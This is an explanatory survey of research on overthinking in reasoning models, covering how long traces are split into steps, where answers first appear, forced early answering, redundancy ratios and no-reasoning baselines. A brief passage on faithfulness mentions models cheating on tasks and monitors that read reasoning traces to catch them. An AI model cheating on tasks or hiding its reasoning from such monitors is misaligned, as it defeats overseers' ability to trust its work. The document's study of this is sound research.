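# Overthinking in reasoning models and how much of a long reasoning trace can be removed

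## Reasoning traces and the claim that models overthink

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it gives a final answer. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, and it computes each token from everything before it, including its own output. The working it writes for one question is the trace. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, encloses the trace in a pair of tags and writes the answer for the user after the closing tag.

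Reasoning traces can run to many pages. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with no separate reasoning phase, wrote 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote under 7,000 tokens for the easier competition problems, over 18,000 for the hardest, and fewer than 100 for 1+1.

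Many researchers now argue that much of this writing is waste. They usually call it overthinking, a label Chen and colleagues applied in 2024 to models that reasoned at length over sums like 2+3. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, describe three-step problems that draw thirty-step traces full of checking and rephrasing. Definitions of the term differ. Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink It*, a survey of efficient reasoning, apply it to any unnecessarily long or redundant trace, whether or not the answer suffers. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reserve it for length that degrades performance. It helps to use two terms. Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, and harmful overthinking is continued reasoning that turns a correct answer into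 a wrong one.

### How training on correct answers produces long traces

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and a program used fixed rules to score each one on whether the final answer was right, for instance by running submitted code against test cases, and on whether the working sat between the required tags. The two scores had equal weight, and neither depended on what the working contained.

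The training algorithm then compares the 16 outputs. It takes each output's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, and it makes outputs with a positive result more probable. Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and four have the right answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output scores about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Length isn't part of this calculation, so a correct answer gets the same score after 300 tokens as after 8,000, up to a cap on output length that DeepSeek set at 32,768 tokens and later doubled. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a similar open-source project, uses an even simpler reward: 1 if the answer matches the reference, 0 if it doesn't, and nothing for format.

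Under DeepSeek's reward, responses grew steadily longer over 10,400 training updates, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces began to include checks, restarts and alternative methods. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model goes back over earlier text.

DeepSeek interpreted the growth in length as a sign that the model was learning to reason. That is an inference, since two quantities can rise together without one causing the other. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, argues against treating length as a measure of effort. It cites experiments in which trace length seemed to follow problem difficulty only when the problems resembled the training data. Researchers have offered several explanations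 for why models trained this way continue after they have an answer.

DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning of their own. These distilled models write long traces too, and they appear often in the overthinking literature, partly because anyone can read their traces. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) uses only open models because many commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, show only summaries of their traces. Most measurements of overthinking have the same limit.

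### An invented example

The trace below is invented, with round numbers for convenience. The question is what 18 pens cost if three cost £2. The trace has ten steps of 100 tokens each.

| Step | Tokens so far | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Restates the question |
| 2 | 200 | Divides 18 by 3 and finds six groups |
| 3 | 300 | Multiplies six by £2 and gets £12 |
| 4 | 400 | Confirms £12 from the unit price, two thirds of a pound per pen |
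| 5 | 500 | Tries £2 as the price of each pen and gets £36 |
| 6 | 600 | Rejects that reading, because £2 buys three pens |
| 7–10 | 1,000 | Restate £12 |

Zhai and colleagues describe a more extreme, real trace in which DeepSeek-R1 had to find a + b, given that the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b. In its first step, the model found that x can be anything except zero, so a and b are both 0 and their sum is 0. It then wrote another 85 steps, in which it derived the same result by other routes, considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm, tried a different reading of the notation, and came back to 0. The same paper also gives a counterexample, a base-conversion problem on which DeepSeek-R1 wrote 45 steps, all of them necessary.

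### Cutting a trace into steps

Any claim about how many steps in a trace are wasted depends on what counts as a step, and traces don't come with their steps marked. Belkhiter and colleagues observe that definitions differ with the model, the problem and the purpose of the study. The most common rule is to start a new step wherever the model left a blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this rule as the accepted default but acknowledges that few studies have tested it.

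The use of blank lines depends on a model's formatting habits, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that splitting at them works less well for models that use line breaks sparingly. It also requires a sentence to end before the blank line, to avoid breaking up code and algebra. Zhai and colleagues split at blank lines and before any sentence that opens with a word such as "So", "Wait" or "However", then merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the piece before it. If step 5 of the pen trace were just "Wait, is that £2 each?", their rule would merge it into step 4, and the doubt would no longer be a separate step.

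Other researchers use a language model to split traces into steps. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) splits the text at sentence ends and line breaks, then has a model decide which of these breaks are real step boundaries. This may be only slightly better than using a good rule. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared a parser based on marker words with GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, on 545 traces from graduate-level science questions. The two agreed on 91.5% of the parser's steps, and in nearly all the disagreements the parser had left two steps joined. Because the reference segmentation came from a model, this agreement doesn't show that either method finds the true step boundaries.

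Step size also changes the count. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), 100 traces averaged 111.7 units when cut by paragraph and 182.3 when cut by sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) caps every trace at 100 steps, merging neighbours where necessary, to limit computation. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) merges blocks until steps average about 256 tokens. That rule would turn the ten pen steps into about four, and the first could run from the restated question to the unit-price check. A researcher who tested only the boundaries between merged steps could not tell whether the model needed 200 tokens or 400.

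Zhai and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the 12-word threshold. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the redundant share of the trace stayed between 75.7% and 76.3% for thresholds from 6 to 24 words. However, their main table gives 69.0% for the same model and benchmark. The check is good evidence that the threshold matters little, but weaker evidence for the size of the redundant share.

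### Four questions under one word

Once the steps are fixed, a researcher can measure how much of the pen trace was overthinking by asking when the answer first appears, which prefix (the part of a trace from its start to some chosen point) is enough to produce it, which steps can be deleted, or which steps helped cause the answer. Each question gives a different result for the pen trace.

A reader can find the first-answer point, where the answer first appears, from the trace alone, without access to the model. In the pen trace, £12 first appears in step 3, so 700 of the 1,000 tokens come after that point. The reader has to decide whether to look for the correct answer or the model's final answer, since the two can differ. Reading the trace can't show whether the model was bound to end on £12 once it had written it, and two steps later the same trace has £36.

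To find out which prefix is enough, a researcher has to run the model again. The researcher cuts the trace after a given step, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and records the model's reply, which is called its forced answer. Zhai and colleagues define k* as the smallest number of opening steps after which the forced answer is correct, and the redundancy ratio of an N-step trace as 1 − k*/N. Suppose the pen model replies £12 when its ten-step trace is cut off after step 2, because it can multiply six by two while writing the answer. Then k* is 2 and the ratio is 0.8, although the trace doesn't state £12 until step 3. A sufficient prefix can stop being sufficient as the trace grows. If the model replied £36 when cut off after step 5, k* would still be 2, because it records only the first success.

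The studies also define "enough" reasoning differently. Zhai and colleagues, who count only traces that end correctly, find redundancy ratios between 61% and 93% on two sets of mathematics problems. Guan and colleagues sample 16 answers at every cut, take the shortest prefix that reaches the highest accuracy, and find that 64.3% of reasoning tokens come after it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which a trial answer matches the model's final answer, right or wrong, and reports that 41–52% of tokens come after it. These figures come from different models, tasks and definitions, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Zhai and colleagues start from one step, so a question that the model could answer with no trace still gets k* = 1, whereas Guan and colleagues test the empty prefix as well.

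A deletion test removes one step from a finished trace, keeps the rest and checks whether the answer stays the same. If it does, the step is removable under that test. Step 3 of the pen trace, where the model first reached £12, would almost certainly pass, because steps 4 and 7 to 10 all contain the same number. Each of those steps would almost certainly pass too, but that doesn't show that all of them could be removed together.

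To find out which steps helped to cause the answer, a researcher has to ask what the model would have written if a step had been missing when it wrote the rest. By the other three measures, step 6 is unnecessary. It comes after the first-answer point and outside the sufficient prefix, and deleting it from the finished trace does not change the answer, because four later steps repeat £12. But suppose a researcher returns to the end of step 5, prevents the model from writing a rejection, and lets it continue many times. If a substantial share of those runs end at £36, step 6 helped to cause the answer, because its absence changes how probable each answer is.

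Researchers still dispute whether real traces contain many steps like that. According to a survey by Hu and colleagues, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that make plans or manage uncertainty influence the final answer most, and called them "thought anchors". Step 6 would be one of these. The survey also describes a study by Kang and colleagues in which reflection mostly confirmed an answer the model already had and rarely changed it, which fits steps 7 to 10 better. Zhai and colleagues write that their ratio measures whether the model still needs a step to reach the correct answer, not whether it generated that step in vain. Guan and colleagues similarly warn that their step-by-step accuracy changes do not measure any step's causal contribution.

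The differences matter because every token takes computing time and energy and keeps the user waiting. The sufficient prefix sets a limit on what stopping early could save, which is 800 of the pen trace's 1,000 tokens if something could detect at step 2 that the model had enough. Deleting steps from a finished trace saves nothing on that question, since the model has already written them. The differences matter at least as much to anyone who reads traces to find out why a model is about to do something, because that practice assumes the written reasoning guides what the model then does. If the pen model would reply £12 from the end of step 2 onward and nothing later could change that, such a reader learns very little from the last 800 tokens about where the answer came from. If step 6 stopped the model from answering £36, the reader has seen the model decide its answer. Hu and colleagues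 conclude from work on synthetic tasks that a trace need not be what produces a correct answer, but they also report that monitors can catch models cheating on tasks where the cheating itself takes several steps of reasoning. A redundancy ratio of 0.8 is compatible with either account of the pen trace, and choosing between them takes an experiment on the steps themselves.

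## Where the answer first appears in the text

The easiest way to measure overthinking is to read a finished trace and mark where the answer first appears. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, which they describe as the first comprehensive study of the problem. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3. It wrote 901 tokens and gave the answer 13 times. The first answer took 39 tokens.

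Chen and colleagues define a solution as any part of the output that contains an explicit answer. They used Llama-3.3-70B to divide outputs from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into solutions. The problems came from ASDIV and GSM8K, two sets of school word problems, and from the harder MATH-500. Both models usually wrote two to four solutions per problem, and more for easier problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two hardest, even though its total output grew with difficulty.

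Chen and colleagues then took every output that contained a correct answer anywhere. In more than 92% of these, the first solution was already correct, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. They summarise the waste in a score called outcome efficiency:

E = (1/N) × Σ (σᵢ × T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

N is the number of questions, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the output for question i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the output is correct and 0 otherwise. The score is 39/901, or 4.3%, for the 2+3 output and 300/1,000, or 30%, for the pen trace. Across the three problem sets, the two reasoning models scored between 41.9% and 52.3%, so about half of their output came after the first correct answer.

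The score reflects accuracy as well as efficiency, because an output with no correct answer counts as zero whatever its length. Llama-3.3-70B writes one solution per question, so its 75.4% on MATH-500 is its accuracy. σᵢ requires only that a correct answer appear somewhere in the output, so a pen trace that found £12 and then ended on £36 would still score 30%. The total covers everything the model generated, which for DeepSeek-R1 presumably includes the reply to the user after the trace. That reply has to repeat the result, so even a trace with no waste would score below 100%.

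Later solutions can also be useful because they take a new approach. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions to 2+3 into seven strategies, including counting objects, checking by subtraction and converting to binary. If every solution that introduces a new strategy counts as useful, the useful share of that output rises from 4.3% to 35.8%. By this measure, about half of the pen trace is useful, since step 4 uses a new method and step 5 a new reading of the question. On MATH-500, the score was 71.2% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 66.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Comparing these scores with outcome efficiency suggests that roughly a third of the text after the first correct answer contained new approaches.

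### Counts from 2026

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* estimates that 41–52% of reasoning tokens are redundant, based on tests of three distilled DeepSeek models, an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The questions came from MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The researchers call the first step whose trial answer matches the final one the golden step. For most of the models, half of the questions had reached it by 40–60% of the way through the trace. Because the models are forced to give trial answers, the golden step can come before the trace states any answer.

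Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, used a language model to find the earliest step in each trace that contains the correct answer. The median position was 32.7% of the way through the trace for QwQ-32B and 42.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a smaller Alibaba model. They measured position in steps, which vary in length. If models derive the answer in long steps and check it in short ones, the answer first appears later in the trace when position is measured in tokens.

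### What models do after their first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tracked every answer in a trace, right or wrong. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five mathematics sets: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the AMC (an easier American competition), OlympiadBench and MATH-500. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line alongside its question and recorded every line that offered a candidate answer. The researchers instructed it not to judge correctness or solve the problem. A separate program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

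A reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

That percentage depends heavily on how often a model repeats itself. The pen trace gives £12 twice, £36 once, then £12 four times. Of the six reflections between these seven candidates, four (67%) are confirmatory, one changes the right answer to a wrong one, and one changes it back. If the model had restated £12 another 14 times, the confirmatory share would be 90%, with the same two changes of answer. The pool is also lopsided, because 1,920 of each model's 3,427 traces come from just 60 AIME problems.

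Comparing first and final answers avoids the repetition problem. Averaged over the five sets, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, depending on the model. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, although the average token counts in their appendix give a range of 15% to 41%.

On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1, got 95.2% of its first candidates right and 98.4% of its final answers, which cut its errors by two thirds. All eight models gained on OlympiadBench, by 3.4 to 8.6 points. On the 2024 AIME, no model gained more than 2.1 points and one lost 1.2. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, lost 2.1 points on the AMC, so its overthinking there was harmful on balance.

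Some of the gain may come from extraction errors. If gpt-oss-120b mistook an intermediate number for an answer, the trace would appear to start wrong and then recover, although the reasoning model had never proposed that answer. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the candidates they saw, and a similar error rate among first candidates could account for a good part of these differences.

The same token counts help explain why published estimates of waste vary so much, because they show that harder problems leave a smaller share of the trace after the first answer. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote 49% of its MATH-500 tokens after the first candidate answer, but only 23% of its tokens on the 2025 AIME. Chen and colleagues' score for the original DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 also leaves 49% after the first correct answer, though the close match is partly luck, since the two studies count different things.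 Guan and colleagues, who use forced answers, also find less waste on harder problems, with 78.8% of tokens redundant on MATH-500 and 57.2% on AIME problems.

### Training on traces with more or less reflection

If later text rarely repairs an answer, it's odd that models trained on long traces do so well. Kang and colleagues looked into this by fine-tuning two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made six training sets from mathematics traces that ended correctly and gave the right answer more than six times. For the first set they cut each trace at its first candidate answer, for the second set at its second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the trace then wrote a final answer from each cut.

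Kang and colleagues trimmed every training set to 28 million tokens because longer traces contain more tokens. The set with one candidate answer per trace then held 6,754 questions, and the set with six held only 3,405. Models trained on the six-candidate traces still did better. With traces from Qwen3-8B, the advantage averaged 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. The models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first candidate. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the advantage was 3.8 points, of which 1.15 came from corrections.

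Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more reflection show the model several ways to solve a problem, which would help it on new ones. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, but it does show that text with little effect on the current question can be useful for training. Deleting everything after the first answer in the training traces may therefore make the model less accurate.

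In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues tried to teach models to correct wrong answers. They chose about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They then varied the share of correcting traces in the training data from none to all. Accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points for either model, with no clear trend. The chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. These are small models, and larger ones might learn more from such examples.

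### Wide exploration and late arrival

Averages over many traces can hide different routes to the answer. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, mapped those routes with a tool called TRACE. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split traces from four large open models into "sub-thoughts", self-contained passages that each contain an answer, and to label how each one related to the passage before it, such as a verification, a correction or a return to an earlier path. TRACE then drew a graph with one node for each distinct answer and an arrow for each move between answers, and merged the graphs for similar questions.

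Zhang and colleagues found two patterns when a model tried at least three answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest of the four models, followed the one they call Explorer. Almost any of its answers could be correct, including the early ones, and it often abandoned a correct answer to look at alternatives. The other three models followed Late Landing, in which early answers were nearly always wrong and the correct answer came last, followed by repeated checks.

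They tested early cutting on a date-arithmetic task that requires counting over hundreds or thousands of days. After each sub-thought, they had the model answer from what it had written so far. The Explorer model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was right 63.25% of the time when its trace was cut after eight sub-thoughts and 52.87% of the time with its full trace. For Qwen3-32B, a Late Landing model, accuracy rose steadily to 84.76% at the eighth sub-thought and was 83.84% with the full trace. Cutting its trace after eight sub-thoughts therefore saved tokens but barely changed accuracy, and an earlier cut would have lowered it.

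Ending reasoning after two successive verifications cut the output of both models by about half. Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy rose to 62.23%, but Qwen3-32B's fell about 15 points from its full-trace accuracy, to 68.90%. Presumably Qwen3-32B often verified a wrong answer twice before reaching the right one.

This evidence is limited. Only one model showed the Explorer pattern, so the cause could be its size, its training or something else. Zhang and colleagues also chose the eighth sub-thought after seeing the accuracy at every point on the same task.

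### How the matching rule changes the count

Chen et al. and Tu et al. look for the correct answer in the trace, while *Stop When Reasoning Converges* looks for the model's final answer. The two rules agree on a trace that ends correctly but can differ greatly on one that doesn't. The table applies both rules to the pen trace and to three altered versions of it.

| Version of the 1,000-token pen trace | Tokens after the first correct answer | Tokens after the first mention of the final answer |
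|---|---|---|
| As written | 700 | 700 |
| Accepts £36 in step 5 and restates it to the end | 700 | 500 |
| Gives £36 in step 3 and in every later step | No correct answer | 700 |
| Guesses £12 in step 1, then continues as written | 900 | 900 |

In the version where the model never finds £12, a count based on the final answer gives 700 tokens of overthinking, although the model needed better reasoning rather than less. In the version where it accepts £36 in step 5, a count based on the correct answer includes that step as ordinary waste, although it made the answer wrong.

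A trace's final answer can also differ from the one the model would usually reach. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes an experiment in which models completed their traces again from many earlier points. On some problems, the original trace ended on a wrong answer, but the most common answer among the new completions was right. Searching such a trace for its final answer means searching for an answer that isn't the model's most common one.

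A text count also treats a guess the same as a derivation. In the guessing version, it makes 900 tokens look redundant even though the model worked out the answer only in step 3. Kang and colleagues explicitly accept "So the answer is 5?" as a candidate, and they also accept a line that is one trivial calculation short of the answer. Under that rule, an extractor could plausibly place the pen trace's first answer at step 2, where all that remains is to multiply six groups by £2. The share after it would then rise from 70% to 80%.

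Simple matching rules can place the answer too early or miss it. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a method that splits a trace at blank lines or at words such as "Wait" and "But", then takes the earliest piece that contains the final answer. If a problem asks for the total cost of some pens and the answer is £6, the "six" in "six groups" might count as a match. In multiple-choice questions, the model may argue for an option without ever writing its letter, so the method also treats words that signal a summary or a second thought as signs that the model has reached an answer.

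Using a language model to find answers avoids some of these mistakes, but its output has to be checked. Kang and colleagues had four people review 426 candidates from 100 traces, and the reviewers accepted about 94%. They saw only lines that the extractor had already picked, so the review measured false alarms but not missed answers. Missing an early answer would move the first-answer point later and make the trace look less wasteful. Kang and colleagues also ran two models with two prompts and found that the first answer fell in similar places each time. This suggests that the choice of extractor matters little, although both models could have missed the same lines.

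### Right answers are easier to spot afterwards

The £12 in step 3 was right, but the model has no answer key to check it against while writing. By the end of step 5, its trace contains £12 twice and £36 once. Among Kang and colleagues' eight models, the first candidate answer was wrong 11% to 39% of the time on average. Repetition doesn't show that an answer is right either, because a model can confirm a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

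*Stop When Reasoning Converges* examined the first point in each trace where three successive steps produced the same trial answer. Averaged over 25 combinations of model and benchmark, that answer was wrong 64% of the time. In about 55% of the wrong cases, the full trace later reached the correct answer. The error rate is probably lower for answers that a model writes unprompted, because these trial answers were forced, and a model may give a forced answer before it has worked anything out. But a stopping rule based on first-answer positions has the same problem, because the position of the first correct answer is known only after the trace is complete and someone has marked it.

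The position of an answer also doesn't show what the model would reply if its reasoning ended there. When preparing their training sets, Kang and colleagues cut traces at a candidate answer and had the model reply. It gave a different answer less than 0.5% of the time, but they had already kept only traces that gave the correct answer more than six times, where a model is least likely to change its answer.

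## Cutting the trace short and asking for the answer

A researcher can cut off a finished reasoning trace after each step and make the model answer from the reasoning up to that point. This shows what the model would reply if it stopped early, and how its answer changes as it gets more of its own reasoning to work from. The trace stays fixed, and the model generates only the answers.

Because a model's output varies from run to run, some researchers collect many answers at each cut and record the share that are correct. The table gives invented results for the pen trace, with 16 forced answers per cut.

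| Steps kept | Answers of £12, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 14 |
| 7–10 | 15 at each cut |

Cutting the trace after step 5 stops the model while it is still in doubt. The trace ends with a calculation that gives £36, and the model hasn't yet written the sentence that rejects it, so most replies are £36. If the cut comes one step later, most replies are £12 again.

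### Early-answering tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this method before today's reasoning models existed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they tested faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter chat model, whose chains of thought averaged only four sentences. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, then checked how often the model chose the same option as it did with the complete chain. Once the choice stopped changing, the model had probably settled on a conclusion before writing the remaining sentences.

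The results depended heavily on the task. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Answers to LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, were the second most sensitive to cutting the chain, but the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) ran a similar test and found that, with ordinary chains of thought, models usually gave their final answer even when the chain was cut early.

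Researchers still use this test to measure faithfulness. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) asks a model to answer without reasoning, in at most 50 tokens, and counts its reasoning as faithful if this answer differs from the one it gave with reasoning. The paper acknowledges that this shows whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it influenced the answer, and that asking for only the answer may change how the model handles the question.

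*LIFT* (2025) uses a version based on probabilities. It defines the importance of step i as the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the researcher removes that step and everything after it:

s(i) = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps 1 to i−1)

Using the shares in the pen table as probabilities, with natural logarithms, gives s(3) = log(15/16) − log(14/16) ≈ 0.07 and s(6) = log(15/16) − log(5/16) ≈ 1.1. By this measure, the text from step 3 onward barely matters, but the text from step 6 onward matters a lot, because step 5 introduced a doubt that step 6 had to remove. Each score covers the whole remainder of the trace, so a low score for step 3 doesn't show that every later step was idle.

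### How often one step is enough

Zhai and colleagues applied the test to four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They used 60 school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Each model wrote three traces per problem, and the researchers kept the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended in a correct answer. They tested every cut in traces of up to 30 steps and about 30 evenly spaced cuts in longer ones, forcing one answer at each cut with randomness turned off.

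The redundancy ratio is the share of steps that come after the earliest correct forced answer. In each table cell, the first figure is the ratio when the model answers from its own trace, and the second is the ratio when GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning phase, answers from the same text.

| Model | GSM8K: own / outside reader | MATH-500: own / outside reader |
|---|---|---|
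| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% / 58.1% | 69.0% / 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% / 59.7% | 91.0% / 60.2% |
| Distilled 7B model | 67.5% / 34.1% | 61.3% / 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.6% / 33.5% | 90.9% / 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations, the median trace needed only its first step. The exceptions were both on MATH-500, where the median was two steps for DeepSeek-R1 and five for the distilled model. Harder problems needed more steps, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging 1.6 on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 19 on the hardest. From the easiest level to the hardest, the redundancy ratio fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for the distilled model.

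A single reasoning step can be enough for a model to answer, even when the step doesn't contain the answer. Zhai and colleagues found that the first step was sufficient in a 141-step DeepSeek-R1 trace on a problem about seating people in a circle. That step set up a counting method called inclusion–exclusion. Over the next 140 steps, the model did the count, repeated it with different events and checked it on a smaller case. If the first step gave only the method, the answer must have come from somewhere other than the text. The model may have done the count internally as it produced the reply, or it may have seen the problem in training, since the MATH problems have been public since 2021.

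These ratios also depend on hindsight, since the cut is chosen separately for each trace. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) instead kept the same fraction of every trace. With the first 75%, models still gave over 90% of their originally correct answers. With the first half they gave about three quarters, and with the first quarter nearly half. These losses look large beside Zhai and colleagues' results, in which at least half the traces in seven of the eight combinations had produced a right answer within the first fifth of their steps. The two papers may have used different models and problems. Some of the difference could also come from answers that are right at one cut and wrong at a later one, as in the pen trace, since the redundancy ratio doesn't account for anything after the first right answer.

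### Why the outside reader needs more

Average measured redundancy was always lower when an outside model read the traces than when the model that wrote them did. The difference was about 10 points for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and about 60 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style.

A simpler explanation is that the reasoning model is better at mathematics. Both readers see the question as well as the partial trace, so both can do some of the work themselves. Qwen3 may reach the right answer from a few opening steps because it can work out the rest internally, while GPT-4o mini needs the trace to state the answer. If so, the gap reflects the readers' difference in ability more than any match in style. Testing a stronger outside reader would help separate the two explanations.

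GPT-4o mini's figures don't isolate the content of the text either. The prompt told it to rely only on the partial reasoning, but it could still solve an easy word problem itself, so its ratios of 31% to 60% are best seen as results for one particular reader. They matter to people who read traces to follow a model's reasoning. On MATH-500, GPT-4o mini needed about 69% of a Qwen3 trace before it could give the right answer, while Qwen3 itself needed about 9%. A human reader might likewise be unable to find the answer in the text until long after the model could have given it.

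### Answers with no trace at all

Zhai and colleagues always kept at least one step, so a 60-step trace gets a ratio of 98% even if the model could have answered from the question alone. Many of the most redundant traces may come from such questions.

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled model, without its usual reasoning trace. They replaced the trace with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", followed by the end marker, and the model then wrote its reply. They call this NoThinking, and they compared it with the normal mode on seven sets of problems in mathematics, coding and formal theorem proving, where a program checks each proof.

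On the two theorem-proving sets, MiniF2F and ProofNet, NoThinking did about as well as normal reasoning while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. The MiniF2F result is more informative because normal reasoning proved about 35% of the theorems there, but only 5.5% on ProofNet, which left little room for NoThinking to do worse. On the other five sets, NoThinking was less accurate on a single attempt.

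NoThinking caught up when each method had many attempts. Ma and colleagues measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers to a question are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the pen table, the model gets six of 16 answers right with no trace and 15 of 16 with the full trace. Its pass@1 is 37.5% with no trace and 93.8% with the full one. Its pass@4 is 88.5% and 100%. The gap shrinks from 56 points to 12 although neither method has improved. Catching up at high k therefore shows that a model can sometimes solve a problem without a trace, but not that the trace adds nothing. A user also needs a way to recognise the right answer among the k, which a proof checker provides and most tasks don't.

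With a small token budget, NoThinking was more accurate than normal reasoning on a single attempt. On AMC 2023, it scored 51.3% with about 700 tokens, and normal reasoning scored 28.9%. To match the budgets, Ma and colleagues cut off normal reasoning slightly below NoThinking's average length and forced an answer, so they were comparing short, mostly complete solutions with interrupted long traces. The result shows that a model with only 700 tokens should not use them to start a long trace. With about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning was more accurate on a single attempt.

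*AdaptThink* (2025) used an even simpler version, in which the model's first token is the end marker. It likewise concludes that reasoning helps notably only on hard problems and that skipping it can be better on simple ones.

Guan and colleagues provide the broadest baseline, from six open models. The models averaged 36% across four benchmarks with no trace, compared with 72% with full traces. A separate prompt that asked for an answer without any reasoning gave 37%. Ma and colleagues' main model, which was one of the six, scored 80% on MATH-500 with no trace and 95% with its normal reasoning. On AIME competition problems, it scored 24% with no trace and 63% with its normal reasoning, so most of its success on these harder problems depended on having some trace, though not necessarily all of it.

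### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model with an empty trace may still write out its reasoning in the reply. Ma and colleagues print one AIME problem about logarithms in full. The normal output is 6,099 tokens long. In the trace, the model derives the right answer, 25, then questions whether it can be that simple, tries a pair of values that fails, searches for a numerical solution and eventually returns to 25. The NoThinking output leaves out this search but still gives a worked solution in 373 tokens, starting with a rule for logarithms and applying it to the first equation.

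The same question applies to Guan and colleagues, who allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each forced answer and asked the model to reason step by step on the mathematics problems. Four of their six models averaged fewer than 4,096 reasoning tokens per full trace on MATH-500, so a model stopped at the start could in principle write as much working after the marker as it would normally have written before it. Their estimate that 64.3% of reasoning tokens are unnecessary covers only the tokens before the cut. Because the model can still write a full solution afterwards, the saving in total text could be much smaller.

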